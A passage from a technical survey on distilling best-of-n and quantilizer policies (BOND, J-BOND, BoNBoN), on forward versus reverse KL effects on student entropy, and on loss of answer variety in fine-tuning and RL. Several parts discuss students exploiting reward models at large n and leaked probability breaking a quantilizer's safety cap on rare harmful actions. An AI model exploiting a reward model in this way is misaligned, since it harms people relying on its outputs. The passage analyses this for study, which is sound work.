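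A small KL between student and teacher, in either direction, limits the excess, which by Pinsker's inequality is at most the square root of KL/2. A KL of 0.02 allows up to 10% of the student's probability to lie above the cap, and a KL of 0.5 allows up to 50%. An excess of 10% would be tolerable if the worst answer were merely unhelpful, but not if it were disastrous. If the possible harm has no upper limit, no positive KL is small enough. Sessa and colleagues estimated the divergences from 32 draws per prompt, enough to rank the three losses but too few to detect rare answers whose probability has risen a thousandfold.

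### Why exact rounds multiply the cap

The experiments so far fix n in advance, which Sessa and colleagues consider awkward for three reasons. A larger n improves results until the student starts to exploit the reward model, and nobody knows beforehand where that point is. As n grows, errors in the estimated quantiles also do more damage, and running best-of-n to collect winners eventually takes too much computation.

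BOND avoids these problems by applying a small n repeatedly. Applying best-of-n to the output of best-of-n is the same as best-of-n², because the best of n group winners is the best of all n² answers. After M rounds the result is best-of-n^M. Ten rounds of best-of-2 are equivalent to best-of-1,024, although each round compares only two answers at a time.

The caps multiply in the same way. If each round at most doubles an answer's probability, ten rounds can multiply it by up to 1,024. With a quantilizer that keeps the top 10% of what remains in each round, three rounds leave the top 0.1%, which gives a cap of 1,000. These figures assume that each student reproduces its teacher exactly. If a student overshoots the cap in one round, the error becomes part of the next round's base distribution.

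Repeated rounds can remove most of the randomness even without a mode-seeking loss or training error. In the running example, ten rounds of best-of-2 raise the top-scoring action's probability to 64% and reduce the effective number of actions to about 2.8. The cap no longer has any effect, because 1,024 times the base probability of 0.1% is more than 100%. Three rounds of keeping the top 10% leave a single action.

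The change looks much more gradual when measured by KL. By the formula for rare answers, the KL from the base model is 0.19 after one round of best-of-2 and 5.9 after ten. After the first few rounds, each new round adds close to ln 2 while the cap doubles, so a straight line on a plot of KL against rounds corresponds to exponential growth in the cap.

### J-BOND and its moving anchor

J-BOND, the practical version of the method, does this continuously. It trains the student towards the best-of-2 distribution of a second model, the anchor, which starts as a copy of the base model. For each prompt, it draws one answer from the student and two from the anchor, then fine-tunes the student on the better of the anchor's two. This fine-tuning step is the forward-KL part of the objective.

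For the reverse-KL part, two anchor answers are too few to estimate a quantile, so J-BOND uses a cruder reward. The student's answer gets −ln 16 if it scores below both anchor answers and zero otherwise. An answer at the anchor's median scores below both a quarter of the time, so its expected reward is −(ln 16)/4 = ln 0.5, the log quantile of the median. An answer that beats both anchor answers gets the same reward as one that beats only the worse of them, so the reward does little to push the student toward extreme scores in any single step.

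The long-run pressure comes from moving the anchor. After each training step, the trainer shifts the anchor's weights slightly towards the student's (in the main experiments, by 2% of the difference). The student is then trained to match the better of two answers from a model that has itself improved. The penalty for drifting also depends on the student's distance from the anchor. That distance shrinks as the anchor catches up, so the student can move further from the original model without a larger penalty.

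Iteration removes any fixed cap. If each round were exact, the cap for a run of a given length would be some power of two, but that power rises for as long as training continues. Without iteration, the cap made the reward on XSum level off, sooner for smaller n, because the student was approaching a fixed target. With an anchor that moved to the student's position every 1,000 steps, the reward kept rising.

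Sessa and colleagues regard this as an advantage. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a developer must choose a penalty strength before training, and a poor choice wastes the run. With J-BOND, the developer doesn't have to make this choice. Reward rises steadily and KL from the base model grows linearly during training, and the developer can save versions of the model along the way and keep the best. On XSum, the iterative approach reached the same reward at a given KL as training with a fixed n.

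The choice of when to stop training then plays the role of n. If the student were an exact best-of-n policy, a KL of 5 would correspond to an n of about 400 and a KL of 10 to about 60,000, and a real student can raise the probability of individual answers by more than those factors. Sriraman and Block prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is as good as any method at winning comparisons, but that it exploits the reward model if n is too large. The stopping point needs to be chosen just as carefully, and a rising proxy score can't be used to find it. Carey's choice of q had the same difficulty.

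### The Gemma runs

Sessa and colleagues then trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters to be better conversational assistants, using an equal mixture of the two divergences. They used the 2B model to study J-BOND's settings. Moving the anchor faster made the reward rise more quickly. Adding an extra KL penalty towards the anchor slowed the drift from the base model and improved the reward reached at a given KL.

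On the 7B model they tried five mixture weights from 0 to 1, and the equal mixture again gave the best trade-off. They also compared the gradually moving anchor with one that jumped every 50 steps. The student gained reward at the same rate with both, but the gradual anchor kept it considerably closer to the base model.

The comparison with REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, also used the 7B model. REINFORCE maximised the reward model's score minus a KL penalty, with penalty strengths of 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1. Its results depended heavily on the penalty strength, and J-BOND achieved more reward for a given KL than any of the four runs. The best saved versions from each method also scored differently on standard tests.

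| Test | REINFORCE | J-BOND |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 26.6 | 31.2 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.4 | 54.2 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 26.8 | 28 |
| Big Bench Hard (mixed reasoning tasks) | 53.3 | 54.1 |

The gains in conversation were smaller. A Gemini model scored the students' replies against those of other models on a scale from −1.5 to 1.5. J-BOND led Mixtral 8x7B by an average of 0.07, and REINFORCE led it by 0.04.

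These experiments show that J-BOND produces good single answers, but they give little evidence of how many different answers remain, because reward, KL from the base model and accuracy don't measure variety.

### Variational best-of-n and BoNBoN

Two other groups worked on the same problem at about the same time. *Variational Best-of-N Alignment* (Amini, Vieira and colleagues, 2024) also derives the best-of-n distribution, but trains the student on reverse KL alone. The objective is the average log probability of the student's answers under best-of-n, plus the student's entropy. The entropy term offsets the first term's pull towards the teacher's single most likely answer, so a sufficiently flexible student would match best-of-n exactly.

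Amini and colleagues keep n fixed throughout training, so their target keeps a cap of n. Raising n takes no extra computation, because it is only a number in the reward, but the quantiles must be estimated beforehand. They found that 250 draws per prompt gave estimates indistinguishable from those with 600, and that even 32 gave competitive results. Sessa and colleagues consider this advance estimation impractical for millions of prompts. When they compared variational best-of-n with J-BOND on Gemma 7B, they gave both methods J-BOND's crude two-answer reward. J-BOND did better, but the result doesn't show how variational best-of-n would have performed with its original reward.

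BoNBoN, by Gui and colleagues, fine-tunes the student on the best of n answers and adds a loss that compares the best answer with the worst. Under exact best-of-n, the log ratio to the base model is higher for the best answer than for the worst by an average of (n−1) · (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n−1)), or about 18 for n = 8. The loss trains the student toward that gap instead of pushing the two answers apart indefinitely. Matching the average gap doesn't enforce the cap on each answer, because the student can widen the gap either by making bad answers rarer or by making a few good ones far too common.

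Amini and colleagues tested several methods on writing positive film reviews with GPT-2, a small 2019 language model. They plotted win rate against KL for many training runs and kept those that no other run beat on both counts. Of these, 50% used variational best-of-n, 42% used direct preference optimisation (which trains on pairs of better and worse answers), and BoNBoN and ordinary reinforcement learning accounted for 4% each. Exact best-of-n still did better than every trained student. Plain fine-tuning on the winning samples did poorly, as pure forward KL had on XSum.

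A second test, on summarising Reddit posts with n = 100, varied the sampling temperature. Lower temperatures make a model choose its most probable words more often. Variational best-of-n clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning at temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5, and the two performed similarly at 0.75 and 1. BoNBoN was competitive only at the lower temperatures.

Sampling at a low temperature can push an answer's probability above the cap even if training has worked perfectly. Suppose a student gives one answer a probability of 50% and ten others 5% each, exactly as its teacher does. A temperature of 0.5, if applied to whole answers, squares and rescales these probabilities, which raises the first answer's share to 91%. Developers usually apply temperature to each token, so the exact effect differs, but the student's output distribution still changes from the one that training matched to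 best-of-n.

### Which released models used BOND

In the first version of *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) listed the released models that Google had fine-tuned with J-BOND: Gemma 1.1 2B and 7B, RecurrentGemma 2B and 9B, and CodeGemma 1.1. Google released these models within months of developing the method.

According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google later used improved versions of BOND and of two methods that average the weights of several reward models or policies in the reinforcement-learning phase for Gemma 3. The rewards included human feedback, the results of running code and correct answers to mathematics problems. The report doesn't specify the improvements, so it is unclear whether the anchor still moved without limit.

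Google likely used some form of BOND to post-train Gemma 4, which it released in April 2026, but this is unconfirmed. It seems likely because Kili Technology, which sells data-labelling services, reports that Google describes the model's post-training as similar to Gemma 3's.

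## Forward and reverse KL: how the training loss changes the student's entropy

BOND mixes forward and reverse KL because the two tend to have opposite effects on a student's entropy. Zucchet and Linderman worked out when each effect occurs and how large it is, first by analysing a toy model mathematically and then in real language models.

They began by separating two choices that developers usually make together. A language model writes one token at a time, so training can compare the student's next-token probabilities with the teacher's at every point in a text. The first choice is whether the teacher writes that text (off-policy distillation) or the student does (on-policy distillation). The second is which divergence measures the mismatch at each token. Forward KL between whole answers implies teacher-written text and forward KL at each token, while reverse KL between whole answers implies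 student-written text and reverse KL at each token. If the loss is defined token by token from the start, all four combinations are possible, and researchers can test which choice changes the entropy.

### A toy model with too little capacity

In the toy model, a "context" stands for the text so far. Each context has a fixed random list of 128 numbers. The student multiplies this list by a weight matrix to get a score (a logit) for each of 64 tokens, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The teacher is a random distribution for each context, with an effective number of tokens between 1 and 16. The student can match every teacher distribution when there are few contexts, but can only approximate them when there are thousands, because all contexts share one weight matrix.

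With few contexts, both divergences gave the student almost exactly the teacher's entropy. With more contexts, forward KL always raised the student's entropy above the teacher's. Reverse KL usually lowered it below the teacher's, but raised it above when there were very many contexts or when the teacher's distribution was very spread out.

Forward and reverse KL push the student's weights in the same direction once the student is close to its teacher, meaning that the ratio of student to teacher probability is near 1 for every token, however rare. A small average KL doesn't establish this, because the average gives rare tokens hardly any weight.

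### The forward-KL identity

For forward KL, Zucchet and Linderman proved an exact result. Once training has reached a point where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the loss,

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + remaining forward KL,

with all three terms averaged over the training contexts. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up more uncertain than the teacher, by exactly the amount of the mismatch.

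Suppose a student is so limited that it must give the same word probabilities in two contexts, A and B. One word suits both contexts, one suits only A, and one suits only B.

| | Shared word | A's word | B's word | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher in context A | 50% | 49% | 1% | 0.74 |
| Teacher in context B | 50% | 1% | 49% | 0.74 |
| Best student under forward KL | 50% | 25% | 25% | 1.04 |
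| Best student under reverse KL | 78% | 11% | 11% | 0.68 |

The student that minimizes forward KL is the average of the two teacher distributions. Its remaining KL is 0.30 in each context, and 0.74 + 0.30 = 1.04, which matches the identity.

The proof relies on multiplying all the student's logits by the same number. A number slightly above 1 makes every prediction more confident, and a number slightly below 1 makes every prediction less confident. At the end of training, neither change can reduce the loss, so the student's log probabilities must have the same average over tokens drawn from the teacher as over tokens drawn from the student. With the sign reversed, the average over the student's tokens is the student's entropy, and the average over the teacher's tokens is the cross-entropy, the usual training loss for language models. The cross-entropy equals the teacher's entropy plus the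 forward KL, so the student's entropy does too. If the student were overconfident, its entropy would be below the cross-entropy, and training would make it less confident.

The proof assumes only a softmax output whose logits training can rescale, which standard language models have. It guarantees higher entropy on average, but not in every context.

Ordinary pretraining is also forward-KL distillation, with the distribution behind the training text as the teacher. The identity then predicts that a trained model's average entropy equals its training loss. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on two families of open models, OLMo 2 (1 to 32 billion parameters) and Pythia (70 million to 12 billion), and found close agreement even though developers usually stop pretraining before the loss fully settles. They conclude that pretrained models tend to assign some probability to text outside the data's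 range and are seldom overconfident in likely tokens. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) explains why training encourages this. The loss on a word grows without limit as the model's probability for it approaches zero, so a model that can't tell which words are impossible avoids large losses by giving every word a little probability.

### Why reverse KL usually lowers entropy

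No such identity holds for reverse KL, but rewriting it shows two opposing pressures:

reverse KL = −Σ student(a) · ln teacher(a) − student's entropy.

The first term penalizes the student for choosing tokens to which the teacher assigns low probability, and the second rewards it for spreading its probability over more tokens. In the example, A's word is a good choice in context A but incurs a large penalty in context B. The student that minimizes reverse KL therefore moves most of its probability to the shared word, which avoids a large penalty in both contexts, and its entropy falls below the teacher's.

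Without a shared word, reverse KL can instead make the student's entropy higher than the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives 98% to A's word and 2% to B's word in context A, and the opposite in context B. Averaged over the two contexts, the teacher's log-probability is the same for both words, so only the entropy term differs between students. The best student splits its probability evenly and has an entropy of 0.69, while the teacher's is 0.10. Something similar happens when the teacher's distribution is very spread out, because the first term then hardly differs between tokens. Zucchet and Linderman never saw reverse KL raise average entropy in their language-model experiments, although it could still do so in some contexts.

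A student with enough capacity can also lose entropy temporarily. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023) tested students with the same architecture as the target in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*. Under reverse KL, the students' entropy dropped sharply early in training, then recovered as they learned the rest of the target's outputs. How much randomness such a student keeps can therefore depend on when training stops.

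### Twelve runs with Qwen3 models

To compare the effects of divergence and sampling, Zucchet and Linderman distilled three Qwen3 teachers, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, into a student with 0.6 billion, training on maths problems. They tested all four combinations of divergence and text source with each teacher, making twelve runs of 800 steps each. They then measured the student's entropy on its own solutions to MATH500, a standard set of 500 competition problems.

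Forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it, with every teacher and with both on-policy and off-policy sampling. On-policy sampling raised entropy slightly compared with off-policy sampling, but the choice of KL direction had two to three times as large an effect. The low entropy previously seen after on-policy distillation therefore comes mainly from reverse KL. Teacher size made almost no difference, probably because Qwen had distilled all three teachers from the same larger models. Each combination was run only once, but the direction of the effect was the same in all of them.

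*Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (Zhao, Xin and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison earlier in the year, averaging three runs, and also found that the choice of divergence affected entropy much more than the source of the text did. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports higher entropy under forward KL at every checkpoint on science questions, but its forward and reverse KL versions also estimated the loss differently.

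Lower entropy often comes with better single answers. Across Zhao and colleagues' tests, reverse KL raised average accuracy by 2.45 percentage points over forward KL. Pass@k was about the same for both after training on the first 128 tokens of each solution, but lower for reverse KL after training on up to 4,096. With the longer solutions, reverse KL brought entropy close to zero and made many answers reach the length limit. A mixture weighted towards forward KL kept most of the accuracy and avoided the overlong answers. An equal mixture, which had worked best for BOND, still produced them.

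The lost entropy also made later training harder. When Zhao and colleagues continued with reinforcement learning, a student trained with reverse KL fell from about 45% to 36% on MATH500, while the matching forward-KL student rose from about 40% to 45%. Forward KL's lower initial accuracy may come partly from how the tests sample answers. In Zucchet and Linderman's runs, forward KL reduced accuracy at a sampling temperature of 1, where a student with higher entropy is more likely to produce a wrong token somewhere in a long solution. At a temperature of 0.6, all twelve students scored between 43.0% and 46.3%, above the untrained student's 42.9%.

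Training with on-policy forward KL can also fail because the student's distribution spreads out too far. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) describes students that generated text so disordered that the teacher's next-token distribution on it was close to uniform over the whole vocabulary. The student's distribution was close to uniform too, so forward KL was small and did little to correct the student. Around steps 10 to 20, entropy approached 12 nats, which corresponds to about 163,000 equally likely tokens.

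Changes in entropy can compound if the teacher changes along with the student. Zucchet and Linderman tested this with self-distillation, in which the teacher is the student with extra information, such as a successful solution to the same problem. This information lowers the teacher's entropy. Training the student to match the teacher lowers the student's entropy too, and the reduction carries over to the next teacher. On chemistry questions with a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, entropy collapsed under reverse KL. It also collapsed under an intermediate divergence when the teacher was always the latest student. A teacher that moved only 5% of the way towards the student at each update prevented the collapse, at least during these runs. BOND's anchor also moves gradually, but its target still narrows with each round.

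### Adding forward KL where the teacher is unsure

Jin and colleagues distilled Qwen3-8B into a 1.7-billion-parameter student with on-policy reverse KL, then compared the two models' token entropies on competition problems. They counted a token as high-entropy if the model's distribution at that point had an entropy of at least 1.0 nat, equivalent to an even choice among about 2.7 tokens. Of the teacher's tokens, 18.5% were high-entropy, compared with 6.8% of the student's. The paper's statement that the student retains "only 6.8% of high-entropy tokens" could be misread as a 93% loss, but the student's share is a little over a third of the teacher's. The two models looked similar at lower entropies, so most of the loss was at points where the teacher had several plausible next tokens.

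They also found that students trained with reverse KL learn poorly from an uncertain teacher. In a test with 80 options, they trained a student on single samples and counted how often its most probable option changed. It changed about 7 times with a confident teacher and 84 times with an uncertain one.

The remedy keeps the reverse-KL loss at every token of the student's answer and adds a forward-KL loss where the teacher's entropy is above 0.8, about 15–20% of tokens. To save computation and avoid teaching the student very unlikely tokens, the added loss covers only the teacher's 16 most probable tokens. The student still learns quickly where the teacher's entropy is low, and the added loss penalizes it for dropping alternatives where the entropy is high. Besides improving the 4-billion-parameter student, the method raised pass@8 by 1.37 points for a 0.6-billion-parameter student and by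 2.39 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter one.

Jin and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for high entropy. This kept entropy about as high as their own method did, but the student's probabilities matched the teacher's less well at the uncertain points, and its accuracy on MATH500 was 66.9%, compared with 68.7% for their method. This matters for a quantilizer because the cap depends on which outputs get the probability, which an entropy bonus doesn't control.

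### A quantilizer as the teacher

Unlike these teachers, a quantilizer gives zero probability to everything below its cut-off. A softmax student gives some probability to every output, so its reverse KL from a quantilizer is infinite, however good the student is. Go and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained models on a base distribution filtered to texts containing a chosen word, such as "amazing". They could neither train on reverse KL nor measure it for that target.

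Forward KL stays finite, and Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, show that it splits into two parts. Their target keeps the correct answers of a base model in their original proportions, so it has the same form as a quantilizer's. If m is the share of the student's probability that falls on accepted outputs, then

forward KL = −ln m + forward KL within the accepted set.

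The first part measures leakage, the probability that the student gives to rejected outputs. The second measures how much the student distorts the proportions among accepted outputs, including by dropping some of them. In one of their examples, the target gives 50% each to two accepted outputs. A student that gives 33% to each and leaks 34% has a forward KL of 0.42. Another that gives them 80% and 10% and leaks 10% has a forward KL of 0.57. Forward KL is therefore lower for the student that leaks more than three times as much, because that student keeps the right proportions.

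Both errors can break the cap. The table applies them to the running example, a quantilizer that chooses evenly among the top ten of 1,000 actions and so has a cap of 100. The last row adds an eleventh-ranked action that has a one-in-a-million probability under the base distribution.

| Student | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Largest rise over base probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0 | 0 | 100 times |
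| Drops five of the ten actions and chooses evenly among the rest | Infinite | 0.69 | 200 times |
| Leaks 1%, spread evenly over the 990 rejected actions | 0.01 | Infinite | 99 times |
| Leaks 1% onto the one-in-a-million action | 0.01 | Infinite | 10,000 times |

A student that drops some accepted actions breaks the cap, because the quantilizer already gives every accepted action as much probability as the cap allows. Moving probability from one accepted action to another therefore puts the second over the cap. A student that keeps half of the accepted probability, with the relative probabilities of the remaining actions unchanged, is equivalent to a quantilizer with half the q, and its cap doubles.

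The harm from leaked probability depends on which actions receive it. If the leaked 1% is spread over the 990 rejected actions, each is far less likely than under the base distribution. If the same 1% all goes to the one-in-a-million action, and that action does a million units of damage, the student's expected damage is 10,000. The base distribution's expected damage from that action is 1, so the guarantee would have limited the student's to 100. The two students have the same forward KL and the same reverse KL, so neither measure distinguishes the safe student from the dangerous one.

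A student that starts as a copy of the base model may leak mostly onto outputs that were already common, which is harmless. But it might also generalise from the selected answers to new ones that the base model would almost never give. Even small leaks add up in long answers. If a student puts 0.1% of its probability at each step on tokens the teacher would not produce there, about 63% of its 1,000-token answers will contain at least one such token.

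Developers can make reverse KL finite by softening the cut-off. One way is reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for accepted answers, 0 for rejected ones and a KL penalty of strength β. Its target divides the relative weight of rejected answers by exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that this target approaches the exact filter as β goes to zero. However, as β shrinks, the loss from giving probability to rejected answers grows in proportion to 1/β, while the loss from distorting the proportions of accepted answers does not. The total loss then depends almost entirely on whether answers are accepted, and at β = 0 it has no term that preserves variety.

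Kruszewski and colleagues saw both errors in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check them. Forward KL raised the share of single attempts that succeeded from 55% to 62%, and a divergence very close to reverse KL raised it to 72%. But the near-reverse divergence also cut the effective number of different proof commands from about 17 to about 5, while forward KL cut it only to about 14. With 256 attempts per theorem, the forward-KL model proved 88.0% of the test theorems and the near-reverse model proved 81.5%, below the untrained model's 86.5%.

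### Fine-tuning on the selected samples

A developer who distils a quantilizer usually has only its samples. The quantilizer's next-token probabilities are hard to compute because they depend on how likely each possible continuation is to end above the cut-off. Zucchet and Linderman point out that reverse KL cannot be used without those probabilities. That leaves ordinary fine-tuning on the selected samples, which minimises forward KL.

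Ordinary fine-tuning on ample selected samples therefore need not lose any entropy relative to those samples. By the identity, a student trained until its loss settles has, on average over the training data, at least as much entropy as the distribution it learned from. The student is more likely to err by leaking probability onto outputs that the selection removed.

The student's entropy can still be far below the base model's, because selection lowers entropy before training starts. In the running example, selecting the top ten actions lowers entropy from 6.91 to 2.30, and a student that perfectly matches the selected samples also has an entropy of 2.30. Zucchet and Linderman saw OLMo 2's entropy fall during fine-tuning because the fine-tuning data were less varied. A developer has to compare the student with the selected samples to find out whether training has removed randomness.

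Many samples are needed because the identity treats the training set as the teacher. If the set has only one answer to each question, almost every point in the text has a single recorded continuation, so the teacher has almost no entropy. A student trained repeatedly on a small set can learn to reproduce it, and then forward KL no longer preserves the student's randomness.

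## Collapse among equally good answers: fine-tuning Gemma and Qwen on maths

Repeated training on a small set of solutions can remove most of a model's randomness, even with a loss that should preserve it. In *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small language models on worked maths solutions and tracked how varied their answers remained. They used cross-entropy loss, which minimises forward KL, but the models came to give nearly the same solution every time they were given the same question.

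### Ten passes over 30,000 solutions

Dang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-0.5B, which have about 2 billion and 0.5 billion parameters, on 30,000 examples from MetaMath, a dataset that rephrases and extends questions from GSM8K and MATH. They trained for ten epochs (passes through the whole training set) and saved checkpoints (copies of the weights) along the way. They then sampled 100 solutions to every test question from each checkpoint and calculated pass@k from the share that were correct.

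For Gemma on GSM8K, they also measured variety in three ways:

- the share of distinct final answers among the 100 solutions
- the share of distinct sequences of arithmetic operations
- how close the solutions were in meaning, judged by a separate model that turns texts into lists of numbers.

Variety fell on all three measures as training continued, and most of the probability ended up on a single line of reasoning for each question. Pass@1 kept rising, while pass@4 and pass@32 peaked early and then fell.

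Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions because pass@k also depends on how success is spread over the questions. For two attempts the relation is exact:

average pass@2 = 1 − (average error rate)² − variance of the success rate across questions.

Suppose an early checkpoint has a 50% chance of solving each question, so its pass@2 is 75%. A later one always solves 60% of the questions and never solves the rest, so its pass@1 has risen to 60% but its pass@2 has fallen to 60%. Dang and colleagues prove an upper bound of the same form on pass@k for larger k. In their tests, the model moved towards getting individual questions nearly always right or nearly always wrong.

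Some of the lost variety consists of mistakes that the model no longer makes. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) separated this effect from the loss of variety among correct answers, using 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, a family of open models. On maths tasks, 57–64% of the fall in variety remained when they compared only correct answers.

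### Overconfidence and the size of the training set

Dang and colleagues attribute the collapse to overconfidence, which they illustrate with a linear classifier that sorts points into two classes. Once the classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its weights lowers the loss further, so training drives its probabilities towards 0 and 1. In their simulation, pass@1 rose and pass@k fell, as in the language models. They think something similar happens in large models, but prove it only for the linear case.

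This is compatible with Zucchet and Linderman's entropy identity, which treats the training set as the teacher. Suppose a teacher solves a question by algebra half the time and by trial and error otherwise, and the training set contains only one of its algebraic solutions. A student that always gives that solution has zero loss on the example, but its forward KL from the real teacher is infinite. Training can therefore keep lowering the loss while the student moves further from the teacher.

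With enough data, the student can't do this. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. They prove that

|student's collision probability − teacher's| ≤ √(forward KL),

where the forward KL is from the true teacher distribution, not from the training set. If a teacher chooses evenly among ten answers, its collision probability is 10%. A student with a forward KL of 0.01 can have a collision probability of at most 20%, the same as an even choice among five answers.

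They tested this by fine-tuning four models, including an instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B, on people's answers to three large opinion surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the models repeated themselves 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as people did. The fourth, Qwen3.5-2B, began close to the human level, but a small amount of training made it worse, and its collision probability reached 2.2 times the human level on one survey. Beyond about 3,000 examples, all the models were within 10% of the human level at the median on every survey.

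Dang and colleagues used ten times as many examples, but a maths solution can take a vast number of forms, and a training set includes few of them for any one question. A survey answer, by contrast, is one choice from a short list, and many people answered each survey question. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* supports this explanation with evidence from board games.

In that 2026 study, standard fine-tuning often reduced the models' entropy more than their accuracy required. Training on several optimal moves for each position partly prevented this loss.

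A large dataset can also be narrow. Karouzos and colleagues found that an Olmo 3 model fine-tuned on about 2.3 million reasoning examples from two teacher models had lost 62% of the base model's variety in meaning. They attribute this to the similarity of the two teachers' answers. A student trained on such data can match it well and still be far narrower than the base distribution. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, also found narrowing across several model families. They attribute it both to models neglecting rare patterns in small datasets and to models forgetting what they learned in pretraining.

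### When repetition helps

Training repeatedly on the same examples doesn't always lower pass@k. In *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026) fixed the number of training updates at 51,200 and varied the number of distinct examples. They trained the models on long reasoning traces and tested them on two maths competitions and a science test. The table gives the models' average pass@k, with 16 attempts per competition problem and four per science question.

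| Training data | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 examples, once | 40.1% | 35.2% | 28.8% |
| 3,200 examples, 16 times | 68.5% | 70.9% | 50.7% |
| 1,600 examples, 32 times | 73.7% | 61.6% | 49.7% |
| 400 examples, 128 times | 71.5% | 61.4% | 37.6% |

Olmo's entropy on held-out examples fell as repetition increased, yet its pass@k rose. Much of the gain probably came from learning to finish answers within the length limit, since unfinished answers count as wrong. Olmo finished only 24% of its answers after one pass and 89% after 32. Both Qwen models eventually lost pass@k with more repetition, as Dang's models had.

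The best amount of repetition also depends on whether reinforcement learning follows. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) found that, in models of up to 12 billion parameters, training for up to eight passes could give better scores than two, but worse results after reinforcement learning. Even so, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them. Pass@k at large k predicted the final result better than the score before reinforcement learning did.

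One attempted replication found no consistent collapse. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) compared four released reasoning models, three of them trained by reinforcement learning, with the models they started from. Pass@5 and pass@10 mostly rose along with pass@1. The paper reports that pass@k fell only when pass@1 did too, but its results include exceptions. On a 2024 competition, a model called II-Thought gained 2.5 points in pass@1 and lost 3.6 in pass@10. That competition had only 30 problems, so the loss is about one problem. The comparison stopped at ten attempts, while Dang and colleagues saw the clearest losses at larger k.

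### Why a likelier good action gains more

Dang and colleagues next considered whether reinforcement learning would restore the lost variety. They analysed a bandit, a simple model in which a policy repeatedly picks one action from a fixed set and receives a reward. K good actions, each representing a successful way of solving a problem, give a reward of 1, and one bad action gives a reward of 0. The policy is a softmax over one logit per action.

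REINFORCE changes nothing after the policy picks the bad action. After the policy picks a good action i, whose probability is p_i, REINFORCE raises that action's logit by η(1 − p_i), where η is the step size, and lowers the logit of every other action j by η · p_j.

A good action therefore gains when the policy picks it and loses when the policy picks another good one. If b is the probability of the bad action, the expected change in the logit of good action i is

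p_i · η(1 − p_i) − (1 − b − p_i) · η · p_i = η · b · p_i.

The expected gain is proportional to the action's current probability. If two good actions have probabilities of 60% and 20% and the bad one has the remaining 20%, the expected gains for the good actions are 0.12η and 0.04η. Both earn the same reward, but the first gains three times as much because the policy picks it three times as often. The gap between their probabilities widens, which makes the next gains even more unequal.

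The expected gains vanish as b approaches zero, and from then on chance differences in which actions the policy samples drive the collapse. Dang and colleagues prove that, if the steps are small enough and there is no KL penalty, the policy is certain to converge to a single good action. Their theorem covers both REINFORCE and a simplified form of GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which scores each answer against others to the same question.

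However, one step in the published proof fails. It requires each update to lower, on average, the ratio of a less likely action's probability to that of the most likely action. With two good actions at 50% each and b close to zero, an update multiplies this ratio by e^η or e^(−η) with equal chance, so the ratio rises slightly on average. A weaker conclusion is probably still true. The probabilities change quickly near an even split and slowly near 0 and 1, so after long training the policy will almost always be concentrated on one action, although which action that is might still change.

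Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, derive the same widening gap for GRPO without a KL penalty. With n sampled answers per question, the expected change in the log ratio of two correct answers' probabilities is

η · A · n · (p₁ − p₂),

where A measures how far a correct answer's reward exceeds the group's average. They confirmed the effect in a simulation with three correct outputs, in which the initially likeliest one took over. An answer with a probability far below 1/n also has little chance of recovering. If the policy draws eight answers at a time, an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in fewer than one group in 100, and training can't reward an answer that never appears.

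### A KL penalty keeps the initial proportions

Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each action's initial probability by a factor that depends only on its reward. All good actions have the same reward, so they keep their initial proportions. Dang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE reaches these proportions if it converges, but not that it converges. Training with the penalty therefore can't spread probability more evenly among the good actions than the initial policy did.

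A quantilizer requires these same proportions, since it also multiplies the probability of every accepted action by the same factor. If the good actions start with a combined probability G, the factor under the KL penalty is at most 1/G, which is the cap of a quantilizer with q = G. In the running example, with the top ten of 1,000 actions counted as good and β = 0.1, each good action ends with a probability of 9.96%. This is 99.6 times its base probability, just under the cap of 100. About 0.4% of the probability stays on the rejected actions. Some later training methods are designed to produce these proportions directly.

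The result depends on equal rewards. GX-Chen and colleagues showed that if the rewards differ even slightly, a weak KL penalty can still concentrate the policy on one action. In Dang's bandit, the penalty is measured against the policy at the start of reinforcement learning, which in practice has usually been fine-tuned already. If fine-tuning has put 90% of the probability on one of the ten good actions, the penalty preserves that imbalance. To keep the quantilizer's cap, the penalty must be measured against the original base distribution.

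### Averaging an early and a late checkpoint

To remedy the collapse, Dang and colleagues take an equal average of the weights of two checkpoints, one saved after the first epoch and one from later in training. They adapted this from WiSE-FT, which averages the weights of a fine-tuned model with those of its pretrained version. The averaged models recovered almost all of the lost pass@k and also improved pass@1.

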